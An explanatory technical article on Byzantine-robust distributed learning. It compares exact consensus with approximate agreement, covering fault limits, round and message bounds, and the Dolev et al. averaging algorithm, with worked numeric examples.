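# Approximate Byzantine consensus for robust machine learning: convergence rates and fault limits compared with exact consensus

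## Learning across machines when some may send false data

Byzantine-robust distributed learning studies how several machines can train one model together when some of them send wrong or malicious data. The machines, or nodes, keep their training data local and exchange only the numbers that training produces. Without a central machine that every node can trust, the honest nodes must keep their own copies of the model close together while the faulty ones interfere. Computer scientists have studied two main versions of this kind of agreement problem since the early 1980s. Exact consensus requires all honest nodes to output the same value, while approximate agreement requires only that their outputs lie within a chosen distance of one another and inside a region determined by the honest nodes' inputs.

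### Gradient descent, alone and in company

A machine-learning model consists of a list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input (such as a photograph) into an answer (such as "cat"). We write θ for the list and d for its length, which runs to billions in large models. A loss function measures how badly the model does on given data, and training searches for a θ with low loss.

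The gradient of the loss at θ is a vector, also of length d, that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

new θ = old θ − γ × gradient

where γ, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Take a model with a single parameter and the loss (θ − 5)², which is lowest at 5. At θ = 10 the gradient is 10, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 9. The gradient there is 8, and the next step leads to 8.2. Working through all the data at every step would take too long, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random sample, a batch. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and a larger batch makes it less noisy.

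*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way to divide training across machines. A parameter server sends the parameters θ to n nodes at the start of each round. Each node computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back, and the server averages the n gradients and uses the result to update θ. If every node's loss counts equally, the overall loss is the average of the nodes' losses, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. The server therefore takes the same step as one machine holding all the data would, apart from sampling noise.

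*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) lists three drawbacks of using a server: the traffic of sending a large model to every node in every round, a single global update that may not suit every node, and a single point of failure. In the peer-to-peer setting, each node keeps its own θ, exchanges gradients with all the others, and updates θ using the average. If all nodes start from the same θ and average the same n gradients, their copies stay identical without further coordination.

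It matters that the nodes' models stay close together, because a gradient describes the loss around one particular set of parameters θ. Neural networks have non-convex losses with many separate valleys, so once two nodes' models have drifted apart, a gradient from one may be irrelevant to the other, as El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*.

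### What one Byzantine node can do

A Byzantine node is one that may behave arbitrarily. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which described faulty computer components as traitors among generals planning an attack by messenger. The fault can have any cause, such as a software bug, corrupted data, a hacked machine, or a social-media account whose owner wants to skew a recommendation system. At most f of the n nodes are Byzantine, and the rest are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol. When exactly f are Byzantine, there are h = n − f honest nodes. Analyses usually assume that Byzantine nodes can collude and have access to the algorithm and the honest nodes' vectors, but cannot alter a message between two honest nodes or impersonate another node.

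Suppose three honest nodes hold the gradients 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth, Byzantine node sends 1000. The average of the honest gradients is 2, but the average of all four values is 251.5.

The attacker can also choose the exact average. To make it −5, the attacker sends −26, because (1 + 2 + 3 − 26) / 4 = −5. The model then moves in the wrong direction by an amount the attacker chooses. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine node can force any result from a weighted sum in which every node has a non-zero weight. Changing the weights doesn't help without a way to detect which node should have a weight of zero.

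A robust rule such as the trimmed mean does better. It discards the f smallest and f largest values and averages the rest. With f = 1, the list 1, 2, 3, 1000 is trimmed to 2, 3, and the result is 2.5. Whatever the fourth node sends in place of 1000, the result stays between 1.5 and 2.5. With a trusted server, this might be enough, since one machine holds one list and computes one result.

Without a server, the Byzantine node can send different values to different nodes. Call the honest nodes A, B and C.

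| Node | Own gradient | Value from the Byzantine node | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1000 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | −1000 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |

All three results are reasonable gradients, but they differ. If the nodes started at θ = 10 with a learning rate of 0.1, they now hold 9.75, 9.85 and 9.8. A and B are only 0.1 apart, but if the honest gradients stayed at 1, 2 and 3 and the attacker repeated the trick for a hundred rounds, the gap would grow to 10. Lamport and colleagues recognized at the outset that a shared, robust way of combining values is enough only if every honest party combines the same values.

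The table also shows that the exchange brought the honest values closer together, reducing their span from 2 (from 1 to 3) to 1. If the nodes exchanged these results and trimmed again before updating their models, the span would shrink further. Approximate agreement is based on this observation.

### Late messages and missing ones

How much a node can conclude from a missing message depends on the network. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time, so a node that has sent nothing by the deadline is faulty, and the others can use a default value in place of its message. Blanchard and colleagues use the zero vector as the default in their server model.

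In an asynchronous network, messages arrive eventually but with no time limit, so a node cannot tell whether another node is slow or dead. Because f of the n messages may never come, it has to proceed once it has n − f. The messages it missed may all be from honest but slow nodes, while the ones it has may include f false ones. In the example, A might have to work with 1, 2 and 1000 while the 3 is still on its way. Honest nodes can therefore end up with different lists even when the Byzantine node sends them all the same value.

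Partial synchrony, from *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988), lies between synchrony and asynchrony. Time limits exist in this model, but either their values are unknown or they hold only after some unknown moment. Real networks rarely fit any of these models exactly. A designer who assumes synchrony has to choose a deadline. A long deadline means a long wait for every fault, while a short one causes slow but honest machines to be treated as faulty.

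### What an agreement protocol has to guarantee

In an agreement protocol, each node starts with an input and each honest node ends with an output. The protocol must meet three requirements, and dropping any one makes the problem trivial. Agreement limits how far honest outputs may differ; without it, every node could output its own input. Validity ties the outputs to the honest inputs; without it, every node could output 0. Termination requires every honest node to finish; without it, a protocol could never output anything.

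The exact version of consensus below follows *What is Consensus?* (Nayak and Abraham, 2019), and the approximate version follows *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986).

| | Exact consensus | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | All honest nodes output the same value | Any two honest outputs are within ε of each other, for a chosen ε > 0 |
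| Validity | If all honest inputs equal v, the output is v | Every honest output lies between the smallest and the largest honest input |
| Termination | Every honest node eventually decides | Every honest node eventually halts |

With honest inputs 1, 2 and 3 and ε = 0.1, the outputs 1.98, 2.00 and 2.05 satisfy approximate agreement, as do 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The outputs 5, 5 and 5 do not, because they lie outside the range of the honest inputs.

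The two validity rows differ in a way that matters for learning. The exact-consensus rule applies only when all honest inputs coincide, and gradients from different nodes almost never do. With honest inputs 1, 2 and 3, a protocol in which every honest node outputs 1000 would satisfy the exact definition and wreck the training. So setting ε to zero in approximate agreement does not give this textbook form of exact consensus. Dolev and colleagues note that nodes in a synchronous network can reach identical outputs inside the honest range by first running an exact protocol on each node's input, until all of them hold the same list, and then applying the same averaging function to it. Any fair comparison of exact and approximate protocols should hold the validity condition fixed, because otherwise it confuses what is needed to make outputs identical with what is needed to keep them sensible.

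For vectors, the distance between outputs is normally Euclidean, and "between the smallest and the largest" can be generalized in several ways. The strictest common choice requires the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too strict for models with many parameters and propose requiring the output to lie in a ball instead.

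### Two meanings of "approximate"

In approximate agreement, ε is the distance between the outputs of honest nodes. Much of the machine-learning literature instead uses "approximate" to refer to the distance between an output and the ideal answer. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, use ε for this second distance. They call an algorithm (f, ε)-resilient if, for every set of n − f honest nodes, its output is within ε of a point that minimises their total cost.

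Other papers take the honest average as the ideal. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, work with (f, κ)-robust rules, for which

‖output − honest average‖² ≤ κ × (mean squared distance of the honest inputs from their average).

A smaller κ means a more accurate rule, and the best achievable κ is on the order of f/n. Such bounds are now standard. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), a convergence proof typically needs only a bound on the distance between the aggregate and the honest average, whichever robust rule produced the aggregate.

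Nodes' outputs can be close to one another without being close to the ideal, and vice versa. Take honest inputs 1, 2 and 3 again, with 2 as the ideal. If all nodes output 2.9, they agree perfectly but are all wrong by 0.9. If they output 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, each is within 0.1 of the ideal, but two of them differ by 0.2, so the group fails agreement at ε = 0.1. Outputs that are all within r of the ideal are within 2r of one another. Agreement alone doesn't limit how far outputs can be from the ideal. Validity gives a loose limit, because any point in the honest range is at most D from the honest average, where D is the initial honest spread, the largest honest input minus the smallest.

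Exact consensus is a different goal from the exact fault-tolerance that Liu and colleagues call "extremely difficult (if not impossible)" in practical learning. By "exact" they mean reaching the true honest minimum. That is possible only if the nodes' costs are redundant enough that leaving out up to f members of any group of n − f never moves the group's minimum, a condition that noise or differing data will normally break. They work mainly with a trusted server, where disagreement between nodes does not arise. Nodes can reach exact consensus even on a mediocre gradient. Averaging agreement, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduced for learning, limits both the spread of the honest outputs and the drift of their average.

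### Honest gradients that look false

Honest gradients are often further apart than in the cases so far, where they were close together and the false one was far away. Two hospitals with different patients, or two phones whose owners write in different languages, will compute different gradients from the same θ, and larger batches will not remove this difference. This is called data heterogeneity. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure it by K, the largest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same θ.

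When honest nodes hold different data, a robust rule can discard honest values as outliers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an example in which 51 honest nodes hold +1 and 50 hold −1. The average is about 0.01, but the median is 1, which ignores the nodes holding −1. They saw the same effect when they trained 20 honest nodes to recognise handwritten digits, with the data split unevenly and no attacker present. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, the coordinate-wise median 80.36% and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) 82.60%. Both medians had scored above 97% on identically distributed data, but on the uneven data they learned the common digits and ignored the rare ones.

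An attacker can exploit this by having every Byzantine node copy one honest node, which then counts several times over. Karimireddy and colleagues call this the mimic attack. No filter can catch the copies, because each is a genuine gradient. With 5 Byzantine nodes out of 25 and data that differed between nodes, accuracy fell to 64.27% with the coordinate-wise median, compared with 92.73% with the plain average it was meant to improve on.

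These losses are partly due to the particular rules used. Averaging the gradients in random pairs before applying the geometric median brought its accuracy back to 97.34% in the test without attackers, but this averaging can as much as double the Byzantine share of the inputs. A clipping rule, which limits how far any one vector can pull the result, lost no accuracy in the same test. No rule can solve the whole problem, however, because an unusual gradient may be an attack or may carry rare and valuable data, and the server cannot tell which. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the squared gradient at the final model is at least of the order of (f/n) × ζ², however long the training, where ζ² is an upper bound on the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average. They also found that the error can go to zero if the Byzantine share is small enough and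 the model is large enough to fit every honest node's data at once, since all honest gradients then vanish at the same θ.

Toso and colleagues separate the sources of difference between honest gradients in regression. The differences caused by label noise and finite samples shrink as each node draws more fresh data per round, but those that arise because the nodes' data follow different relationships remain. In that case, the honest gradients average to zero at the θ that is best for the group, but each one still pulls θ towards its own node's optimum. A peer-to-peer protocol that aggregates gradients therefore has to reduce a sizeable honest spread D in every round, including the last.

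## What exact consensus guarantees and what it costs

Exact consensus reduces the honest spread D to zero, however far apart the inputs are. Its requirements depend on the network and on the tools the nodes have, such as digital signatures or random numbers. Most of the theorems concern single-bit inputs (0 or 1). Their limits also apply to gradients, because a protocol that handles any vector can handle two fixed vectors that stand for 0 and 1.

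Many of the proofs deal with broadcast, a problem closely related to agreement in which only one node, the sender, has an input. All honest nodes must output the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be its input. *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (Katz, 2021) shows how to turn either problem into the other when honest nodes are in the majority. If every node broadcasts its input, all honest nodes hold the same list and can output the majority value. To get broadcast from agreement, the sender sends its input to everyone, and the nodes then run agreement on what they received.

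### How many Byzantine nodes a protocol can tolerate

Without signatures, exact consensus requires n > 3f. The smallest impossible case has three nodes, one of them Byzantine. Lamport and colleagues explained it with a sender S and two receivers, A and B, which tell each other what S sent them. Suppose S is honest and sends 1 to both, but B is Byzantine and tells A that it received 0. Validity requires A to output 1. Now suppose S is Byzantine and sends 1 to A and 0 to B, and B truthfully tells A that it received 0. A receives the same messages as before, so it again outputs 1. By the same reasoning B outputs 0, so the two honest nodes disagree.

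Lamport and colleagues themselves warned against trusting such informal arguments, and this one covers only a single exchange of reports. Katz gives a version that works for protocols of any length. Four programs run in a ring: A's, B's and two copies of the sender's, with the copy next to A holding input 0 and the copy next to B holding input 1. A and B cannot distinguish this from a three-node run in which a Byzantine sender simulates both copies, so they must output the same value. A and the copy with input 0 cannot distinguish it from a run with an honest sender and a Byzantine B, so A must output 0. Likewise, B must output 1, so no protocol can meet all three requirements.

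Three nodes cannot reach exact consensus if one is Byzantine, and this rules out any protocol that tolerates f Byzantine nodes among n ≤ 3f. If such a protocol existed, three nodes could run it by each simulating at most f of its n nodes. A single Byzantine node among the three would then control no more simulated nodes than the protocol tolerates, so the three would reach consensus, which is impossible. Exact consensus therefore requires at least 3f + 1 nodes, which means four to tolerate one Byzantine node and 31 to tolerate ten.

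A digital signature lets any node verify who wrote a message, even after other nodes have passed it on. The ring argument fails with signatures because a Byzantine node can no longer simulate an honest node whose signature it cannot forge. In the three-node example, B would have to show A a 0 that S had signed. With signatures, broadcast in a synchronous network works for any f < n, but agreement still needs n > 2f. Suppose n = 2f, with half the nodes holding 0 and half holding 1. If the nodes holding 1 are Byzantine but follow the protocol, validity requires the other half to output 0. If the nodes holding 0 are Byzantine but follow the protocol, the half holding 1 must output 1. When all nodes are honest, the messages are the same as in both of these cases, so each half outputs its own value and the two halves disagree.

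Approximate agreement would not have helped in the three-node case. Lamport and colleagues proved that without signatures it also needs n > 3f, since a protocol that worked with fewer nodes could be used to solve the exact problem by encoding 0 and 1 as two values far apart. In asynchronous networks, approximate agreement on single numbers needs n > 3f with or without signatures, according to *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* (Vaidya and Tseng, 2026). The main disadvantage of exact consensus is that it takes more time.

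### Why f + 1 rounds

In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (1982), Dolev and Strong gave a synchronous broadcast protocol that takes f + 1 rounds, and proved that no deterministic protocol can always finish sooner if n > f + 1.

Their protocol relies on chains of signatures. The sender signs its value and sends it to everyone. A node accepts a value in round k only if the value carries the signatures of k different nodes, including the sender's. The node then adds its own signature and passes the value on, but it does this for at most two values. After round f + 1, a node that has accepted exactly one value outputs it, and any other node outputs a default. A Byzantine sender cannot get a second value accepted by just one honest node in the last round, because the value would need f + 1 signatures, and at least one would come from an honest node that had already passed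 the value to everyone.

The lower bound holds even if faulty nodes only crash. In a proof on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), an adversary crashes one node per round. Here, the state of the system is open if later crashes could still lead to either output.

1. Some choice of inputs is open. Start with all inputs at 0, which forces the output 0, and switch them to 1 one at a time until all are 1, which forces the output 1. Somewhere along the way, switching a single node's input changes the outcome. If that node crashes before sending anything, the others cannot tell the two cases apart, so in one of them the outcome depends on the crash.
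2. One crash is enough to keep an open state open for another round. Suppose it were not, and the next round always settled the outcome: on 1 if no node crashes, but on 0 if node j crashes partway through sending. Let j reach one more recipient each time before it crashes. At some point the outcome flips depending on whether a single node i heard from j. If i crashes at the start of the following round, no other node can tell which happened, so the outcome cannot differ.
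3. The state can therefore still be open after round f − 1. One more crash in round f can leave a node unable to distinguish a case that requires 0 from one that requires 1, so the nodes cannot all decide by the end of that round.

This worst case occurs only if the faults arrive one at a time. If only b nodes turn out to be faulty, the lower bound drops to b + 2 rounds when that is less than f + 1. *From Few to Many Faults* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2025) gives a deterministic protocol with signatures that takes O(b) rounds and tolerates any f < n/2.

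Randomised protocols can finish in an expected constant number of rounds, whatever f is. Long runs are possible but exponentially unlikely. In small systems, however, a deterministic protocol can take fewer rounds. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents protocols for n = 2f + 1 that take an expected 10 rounds if the adversary picks its nodes in advance, and 16 against a stronger adversary that picks them during the run. Dolev and Strong's deterministic broadcast takes four rounds when f = 3.

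### One crash in an asynchronous network

The f + 1 round protocol needs deadlines, which an asynchronous network does not provide. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that without deadlines, no deterministic protocol for exact consensus can guarantee termination if even one node may crash. This holds even when inputs are single bits, messages arrive intact and exactly once, no node is Byzantine, and only some node has to decide eventually.

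A configuration consists of the state of every node and all messages in transit. As before, it is open if either output is still possible.

1. Some starting configuration is open. The argument is the same as in the synchronous case, with the decisive node staying silent.
2. Take an open configuration and any message m on its way to a node p. It is always possible to deliver m, perhaps after some other messages, and end in an open configuration. Suppose it were not. Then there would be two configurations, X and Y, such that delivering m settles the outcome on 0 in X and on 1 in Y, and delivering one other message, m′, turns X into Y.
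   - If m′ is for a node other than p, the order of the two deliveries makes no difference. But starting from X, delivering m first settles the outcome on 0, while delivering m′ first and then m settles it on 1.
   - If m′ is also for p, let p go silent in X. The others must decide without it, since it may have crashed. But p may only be slow. Once they have decided, delivering m to p would still lead to 0, while delivering m′ and then m would lead to 1. One of these contradicts the decision.
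3. Repeat step 2 forever, taking the nodes in turn and choosing each node's oldest waiting message. Every message arrives and every node keeps working, but the configuration stays open, so no node ever decides.

No node crashes in this endless run. The protocol fails because it has to allow for a crash that looks exactly like a delay.

The theorem proves that at least one bad order of deliveries exists, but not that such orders are common. It also does not rule out approximate agreement, because it applies only when outputs must be identical. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result did not make such problems unsolvable in practice, and suggested either making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring termination only with probability 1.

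Randomised protocols take the latter route. When neither value has enough support, each node chooses by flipping a coin. No one can schedule messages around flips that have not happened yet, so the nodes' choices eventually match. Abraham, Dolev and Stern (2020), in *Revisiting Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Computation with Optimal Resilience*, credit Ben-Or and Bracha with the first protocols of this kind that terminate with probability 1 for n > 3f. Those protocols had exponential expected running time. Later protocols give all nodes a common coin, so every attempt has a fixed chance of success and the expected number of rounds is constant. An endless run is still possible, but it has probability zero.

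Under partial synchrony, deterministic protocols can ensure that honest nodes never output different values, however long the delays, and that they finish once delays become bounded, but the fault limit is lower. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement Is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) notes that partial synchrony requires n > 3f even with signatures. *On the Impossibility of Byzantine Agreement for n=3f in Partial Synchrony* (2019), on the same blog, explains that nodes may have to decide before some of them have been able to communicate at all. With n = 3f + 1, protocols typically wait to hear from 2f + 1 nodes before deciding. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 nodes, including an honest one, which will not support two different values. With n = 3f, a node can wait for only 2f nodes, and two groups of that size may have only Byzantine nodes in common.

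| Network | Fault limit without signatures | Fault limit with signatures | Deterministic protocols | Randomised protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | n > 3f | n > 2f | f + 1 rounds in the worst case | Expected constant number of rounds |
| Partially synchronous | n > 3f | n > 3f | Finish once delays are bounded | Not needed for termination |
| Asynchronous | n > 3f | n > 3f | Cannot guarantee termination | Expected constant number of rounds |

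### How many messages

Dolev and Reischuk (1982) proved in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement* that, even with signatures, every deterministic protocol has a run in which honest nodes send at least (n − 1)/2 or (1 + f/2)² messages, whichever is larger. Without signatures, the lower bound is n(f + 1)/4 messages.

The proof of the quadratic part starts with nodes that receive no messages. They still have to output something, so suppose that enough of them would output 1. Let an honest sender broadcast 0, and let 1 + f/2 of those nodes be Byzantine, each ignoring the first f/2 messages it gets. If honest nodes send at most f/2 messages to one of these Byzantine nodes, p, the adversary could instead have corrupted the nodes that send to p and left p honest. Then p would receive nothing and output 1, while the other honest nodes would see no difference and output 0. To prevent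 this disagreement, the honest nodes must send more than f/2 messages to each of the 1 + f/2 nodes.

With n = 100 nodes, up to f = 32 of them faulty, exact consensus requires at least 289 messages with signatures and 825 without. Peer-to-peer training already exceeds both minimums, since 100 nodes that all send their gradients to one another exchange 9,900 messages per round.

In *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication*, Lewis-Pye (2026) showed that the quadratic communication comes from spreading the result to every node rather than from deciding it. For f slightly below n/3, a deterministic protocol with communication of order n log n can bring all but a small fraction of honest nodes to the same output. The remaining honest nodes reach that output after one exchange between all nodes and a majority vote. Randomised protocols can avoid quadratic communication if a small probability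 of error is acceptable. The algorithm in *Breaking the O(n²) Bit Barrier* needs about √n bits per node, up to logarithmic factors. Constantinescu and colleagues note that this reduction is lost against an adversary that can corrupt a node after seeing its messages and then delete them before they arrive.

### Agreeing on long inputs

For a gradient, the size of the messages matters more than their number. Let L be the length of an input in bits. For a vector of one million 32-bit numbers, L is 32 million, or 4 megabytes. *Improved Extension Protocols for Byzantine Broadcast and Agreement* (Nayak, Ren and colleagues, 2020) explains why any protocol must send on the order of nL bits when f is a fixed fraction of n. Suppose n − f nodes hold one message and the other f hold a different one. Because the f nodes might be Byzantine, the n − f nodes must output their own message. If the f nodes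 are honest, they must output that message too, so each has to learn all L bits.

Running a one-bit protocol L times takes on the order of n²L bits of communication. Agreeing on a short digest, a fingerprint of the message, and letting nodes that lack the message request it can still take that much, because every Byzantine node can request a full copy from every honest node.

Nayak and colleagues avoid these requests by cutting the message into coded pieces. Their synchronous protocol, for n > 2f with signatures, works as follows:

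1. Each node encodes its input as n pieces, any n − f of which are enough to rebuild it. It also computes a digest that lets others check whether a piece is genuine.
2. The nodes run ordinary agreement on the digest.
3. They run a one-bit agreement on whether the chosen digest matches their own inputs. If the result is 0, they all output a blank.
4. If the result is 1, at least one honest node holds the matching message. Every node that holds it sends piece number j to node j, and node j forwards that piece to everyone.
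5. Each honest node now has at least n − f genuine pieces and can rebuild the message.

The total communication is of order nL + kn², plus one agreement on k bits, where k is the length of a digest or signature. For the 4-megabyte vector with n = 10 and f = 3, each piece is about 0.57 megabytes. The nodes send at most 180 pieces, or 103 megabytes, compared with 360 megabytes if every node sent the full vector to every other node. Newer protocols reduce the overhead beyond nL. Constantinescu and colleagues cite one by Civit and others in which this overhead grows with n times the actual number of faults instead of n².

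### When honest inputs differ

These savings rely on ordinary consensus validity, which does not constrain the output when honest nodes' gradients differ. In that case, Nayak and colleagues' protocol may validly output either a blank or one honest node's gradient. *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication* (Dufay, Ghinea and Paramonov, 2026) lists model updates in distributed learning among the cases where this guarantee is too weak.

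The standard solution, which goes back to Lamport and colleagues, is for every node to broadcast its input and then apply the same function, such as the trimmed mean, to the resulting list. Byzantine nodes can still choose their own entries, but they can no longer give different entries to different nodes.

In the earlier example, honest nodes A, B and C have gradients 1, 2 and 3, and a Byzantine node sends them 1000, −1000 and 2. Trimming these values directly gave 2.5, 1.5 and 2. In one of Lamport and colleagues' protocols for n = 4 and f = 1, the nodes use a second round to tell one another what they received, then take the median of the reports for each node. For the Byzantine node, A, B and C all have the reports 1000, −1000 and 2, so they record 2. For A, B and C each have two truthful reports of 1, so the median is 1 whatever the Byzantine node claims. All three end up with the list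 1, 2, 3, 2 and the trimmed mean 2. After f + 1 = 2 rounds, the spread is zero and the output lies within the honest range.

In an asynchronous network, nodes can rely on a shared list of only n − f inputs, which may omit some honest ones. For vectors, the fault limit also depends on the function used to compute the output. A function that keeps the output inside the convex hull of the honest inputs has a stricter limit, which tightens as the dimension grows.

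Agreeing on the whole list requires sending on the order of n²L bits, since each of n nodes has to obtain n vectors. A plain exchange of gradients between all nodes requires the same order of traffic. In the ten-node example, sending each vector to every node and then running the coded protocol on it would take just under four times the traffic of a plain exchange.

Dufay and colleagues' protocol avoids distributing the whole list. In a synchronous network, it groups nodes into committees, most of which hold values within the range of the honest inputs, and repeatedly reduces the number of committees until few values remain to be compared. It can run on many numbers at once and keep each within its own honest range, so it can give exact agreement with box validity on vectors of fixed-precision numbers. With signatures, it tolerates any fixed fraction of Byzantine nodes below one half. For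 long inputs, it sends on the order of nL log n bits, far fewer than a plain exchange when n is large, but it takes on the order of n rounds. The bound on bits also leaves out constant factors, so it does not show whether a group of ten or a hundred nodes would send fewer bits this way.

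## Approximate agreement on a single number

Exact consensus can take f + 1 rounds because the honest nodes have to remove every difference between their lists. Approximate agreement allows a small difference, so repeated averaging is enough. The synchronous algorithm that Dolev and colleagues published in 1986 applies this averaging to single numbers. It needs n > 3f but no signatures, and each round is a single exchange of messages.

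### One round of the algorithm

In every round, each honest node

1. sends its current value to all nodes, including itself;
2. collects n values, filling in an arbitrary default for any node that sent nothing usable;
3. sorts them and drops the f smallest and the f largest, which leaves n − 2f survivors;
4. keeps the smallest survivor and every f-th one after it;
5. averages the values it kept to get its value for the next round.

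The number of values kept in step 4 is

c = ⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Because n > 3f, c is at least 2.

Take n = 4 and f = 1, so that c = 2. Honest nodes A, B and C hold 10, 12 and 18, and the Byzantine node sends 0 to A, 15 to B and 100 to C.

| Node | Sorted values | Survivors | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10, 12, 18 | 10, 12 | 11 |
| B | 10, 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15 | 13.5 |
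| C | 10, 12, 18, 100 | 12, 18 | 15 |

The spread falls from 8 to 4. The false 15 survives at B but does little harm, since it lies between two honest values. With four nodes, the attacker cannot keep the spread any wider. If the honest values are x ≤ y ≤ z, the lowest result it can cause is (x + y)/2 and the highest is (y + z)/2, and these are (z − x)/2 apart. But it can stop the spread from shrinking by more than half in every later round too.

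With f = 1, step 4 keeps every survivor, so the rule is the ordinary trimmed mean. For larger f, the two rules can shrink the spread by very different amounts. Let n = 10 and f = 3, with four honest nodes at 0 and three at 1. The Byzantine nodes send very low values to the nodes at 0 and very high values to the nodes at 1. Each node at 0 drops the low values and the 1s, so it stays at 0. Each node at 1 drops the high values and three of the 0s, which leaves 0, 1, 1, 1. The trimmed mean would move these nodes to 0.75, shrinking the spread by a quarter. Step 4 keeps just the first and fourth survivors, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5, which halves the spread.

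The attackers can repeat this in every round, because afterwards four honest nodes again share one value and three share another. In general, the attack limits the trimmed mean to a contraction factor of f/(n − 2f), and Ben-Or, Dolev and Hoch (2010) proved in *Simple Gradecast Based Algorithms* that no attack can make this factor larger. With n = 100 and f = 33, the factor is 33/34, and shrinking the spread a thousandfold can take 232 rounds, while the 1986 rule needs 10.

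### Why the values stay in range and converge

Every value that survives trimming lies within the range of the honest values. At most f of the n values a node holds are false, counting any defaults. If the smallest survivor were below every honest value, the f values dropped from the bottom of the list would be too, and the node would hold at least f + 1 false values, which contradicts the bound. The same argument applies at the top. Any average of survivors therefore also lies within the honest range. Since this is true of each round, the final outputs lie between the smallest and largest honest inputs.

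To show convergence, we compare two honest nodes, P and Q. Both receive the same value from each honest node, so their lists differ in at most f entries. Each time P and Q both remove their smallest value, or both remove their largest, they lose at most one shared entry. After 2f such removals, they still share at least n − 3f of their n − 2f remaining entries, so the trimmed lists also differ in at most f entries.

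The values that a node keeps in step 4 are its picks, numbered from 1 to c in increasing order. P's pick number i cannot be larger than Q's pick number i + 1. Q has at least i × f + 1 survivors that are no larger than its pick number i + 1. If P's pick number i were larger than that pick, it would be larger than all of these survivors. But P has at most (i − 1) × f survivors smaller than its pick number i, so Q would have at least f + 1 survivors that P lacks, when it can have at most f. The argument also works with P and Q swapped.

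The two nodes' first picks are the ends of one interval, their second picks are the ends of another, and so on for all c picks. By the last paragraph, these c intervals can overlap only at their ends. They all lie within the honest range, so their lengths add up to at most the current spread. The difference between the two averages is at most that total divided by c. One round therefore has a contraction factor of at most 1/c, and after R rounds the spread is at most D/c^R.

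This works because the picks are spaced f apart. The f false entries can shift a sorted list by up to f places, which is just enough to move each pick to where the next one was. If every pick shifts this way, most of the picked values appear in both averages and cancel in the difference, leaving only the two at the ends.

### Deciding when to stop

If all nodes know an upper bound on D, they can fix the number of rounds in advance as the smallest R for which c^R is at least D/ε. Otherwise, each node calculates its own R, replacing D with the range of the values it receives in the first round, and runs for that many rounds. This range is at least D because the values include every honest input.

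In the example above, with ε = 0.1, A received values with a range of 18, B with a range of 8 and C with a range of 90, so they plan for 8, 7 and 10 rounds. B finishes first, when the honest spread is at most 8/2⁷ = 0.0625. It sends its final value with a tag marking that it has halted, and A and C use this value for B in all their remaining rounds. The honest spread may not shrink in those rounds, but it cannot grow, because every new value still lies within the honest range of the previous round. The smallest planned number of rounds is therefore always enough. A node can also stop early once f + 1 others have sent halting tags, since at least one of those tags is from an honest node.

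A Byzantine node can delay the outputs by sending 10¹² to everyone in the first round. All three honest nodes then schedule 44 rounds, although 7 would be enough. Every further factor of ten adds about 3.3 rounds, so the delay has no upper limit if messages can contain any real number, though the outputs are still correct. Dolev and colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

The number format limits how much false values can inflate the estimate. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would force 132 rounds in this example. *SoK*, a survey of approximate agreement by Ghinea and Liu-Zhang (2025), describes a better fix from a later algorithm for asynchronous networks. The nodes first report to one another which values they received. From these reports, each node computes its own starting value and a range that covers every honest node's starting value but does not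 extend beyond the honest inputs. False values can then no longer inflate the estimate. The extra exchange takes on the order of n⁴ messages but happens only once per run.

Because each round uses only current values, a node that has crashed can easily rejoin. It sends any value, collects the others' values, averages them as usual and re-estimates the number of rounds left. Dolev and colleagues sketch an argument that the limit of f therefore applies to the nodes that are faulty at any one time, so many more than f nodes could fail and recover over a whole run.

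### No one-round rule converges faster

Dolev and colleagues proved that no cautious rule for combining the n values can do better than 1/c. A rule is cautious if, whichever f values are false, its result lies within the range of the others. Any rule that ignores earlier rounds must be cautious to guarantee a result in the honest range.

Take n = 5 and f = 1, so that c = 3, and consider four lists that a node might receive:

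- 0, 0, 0, 0, 1
- 0, 0, 0, 1, 1
- 0, 0, 1, 1, 1
- 0, 1, 1, 1, 1

A cautious rule must return 0 on the first list, because the single 1 may be false, and 1 on the last list, because the single 0 may be false. Getting from the first list to the last takes three steps, so at least one step changes the result by 1/3 or more.

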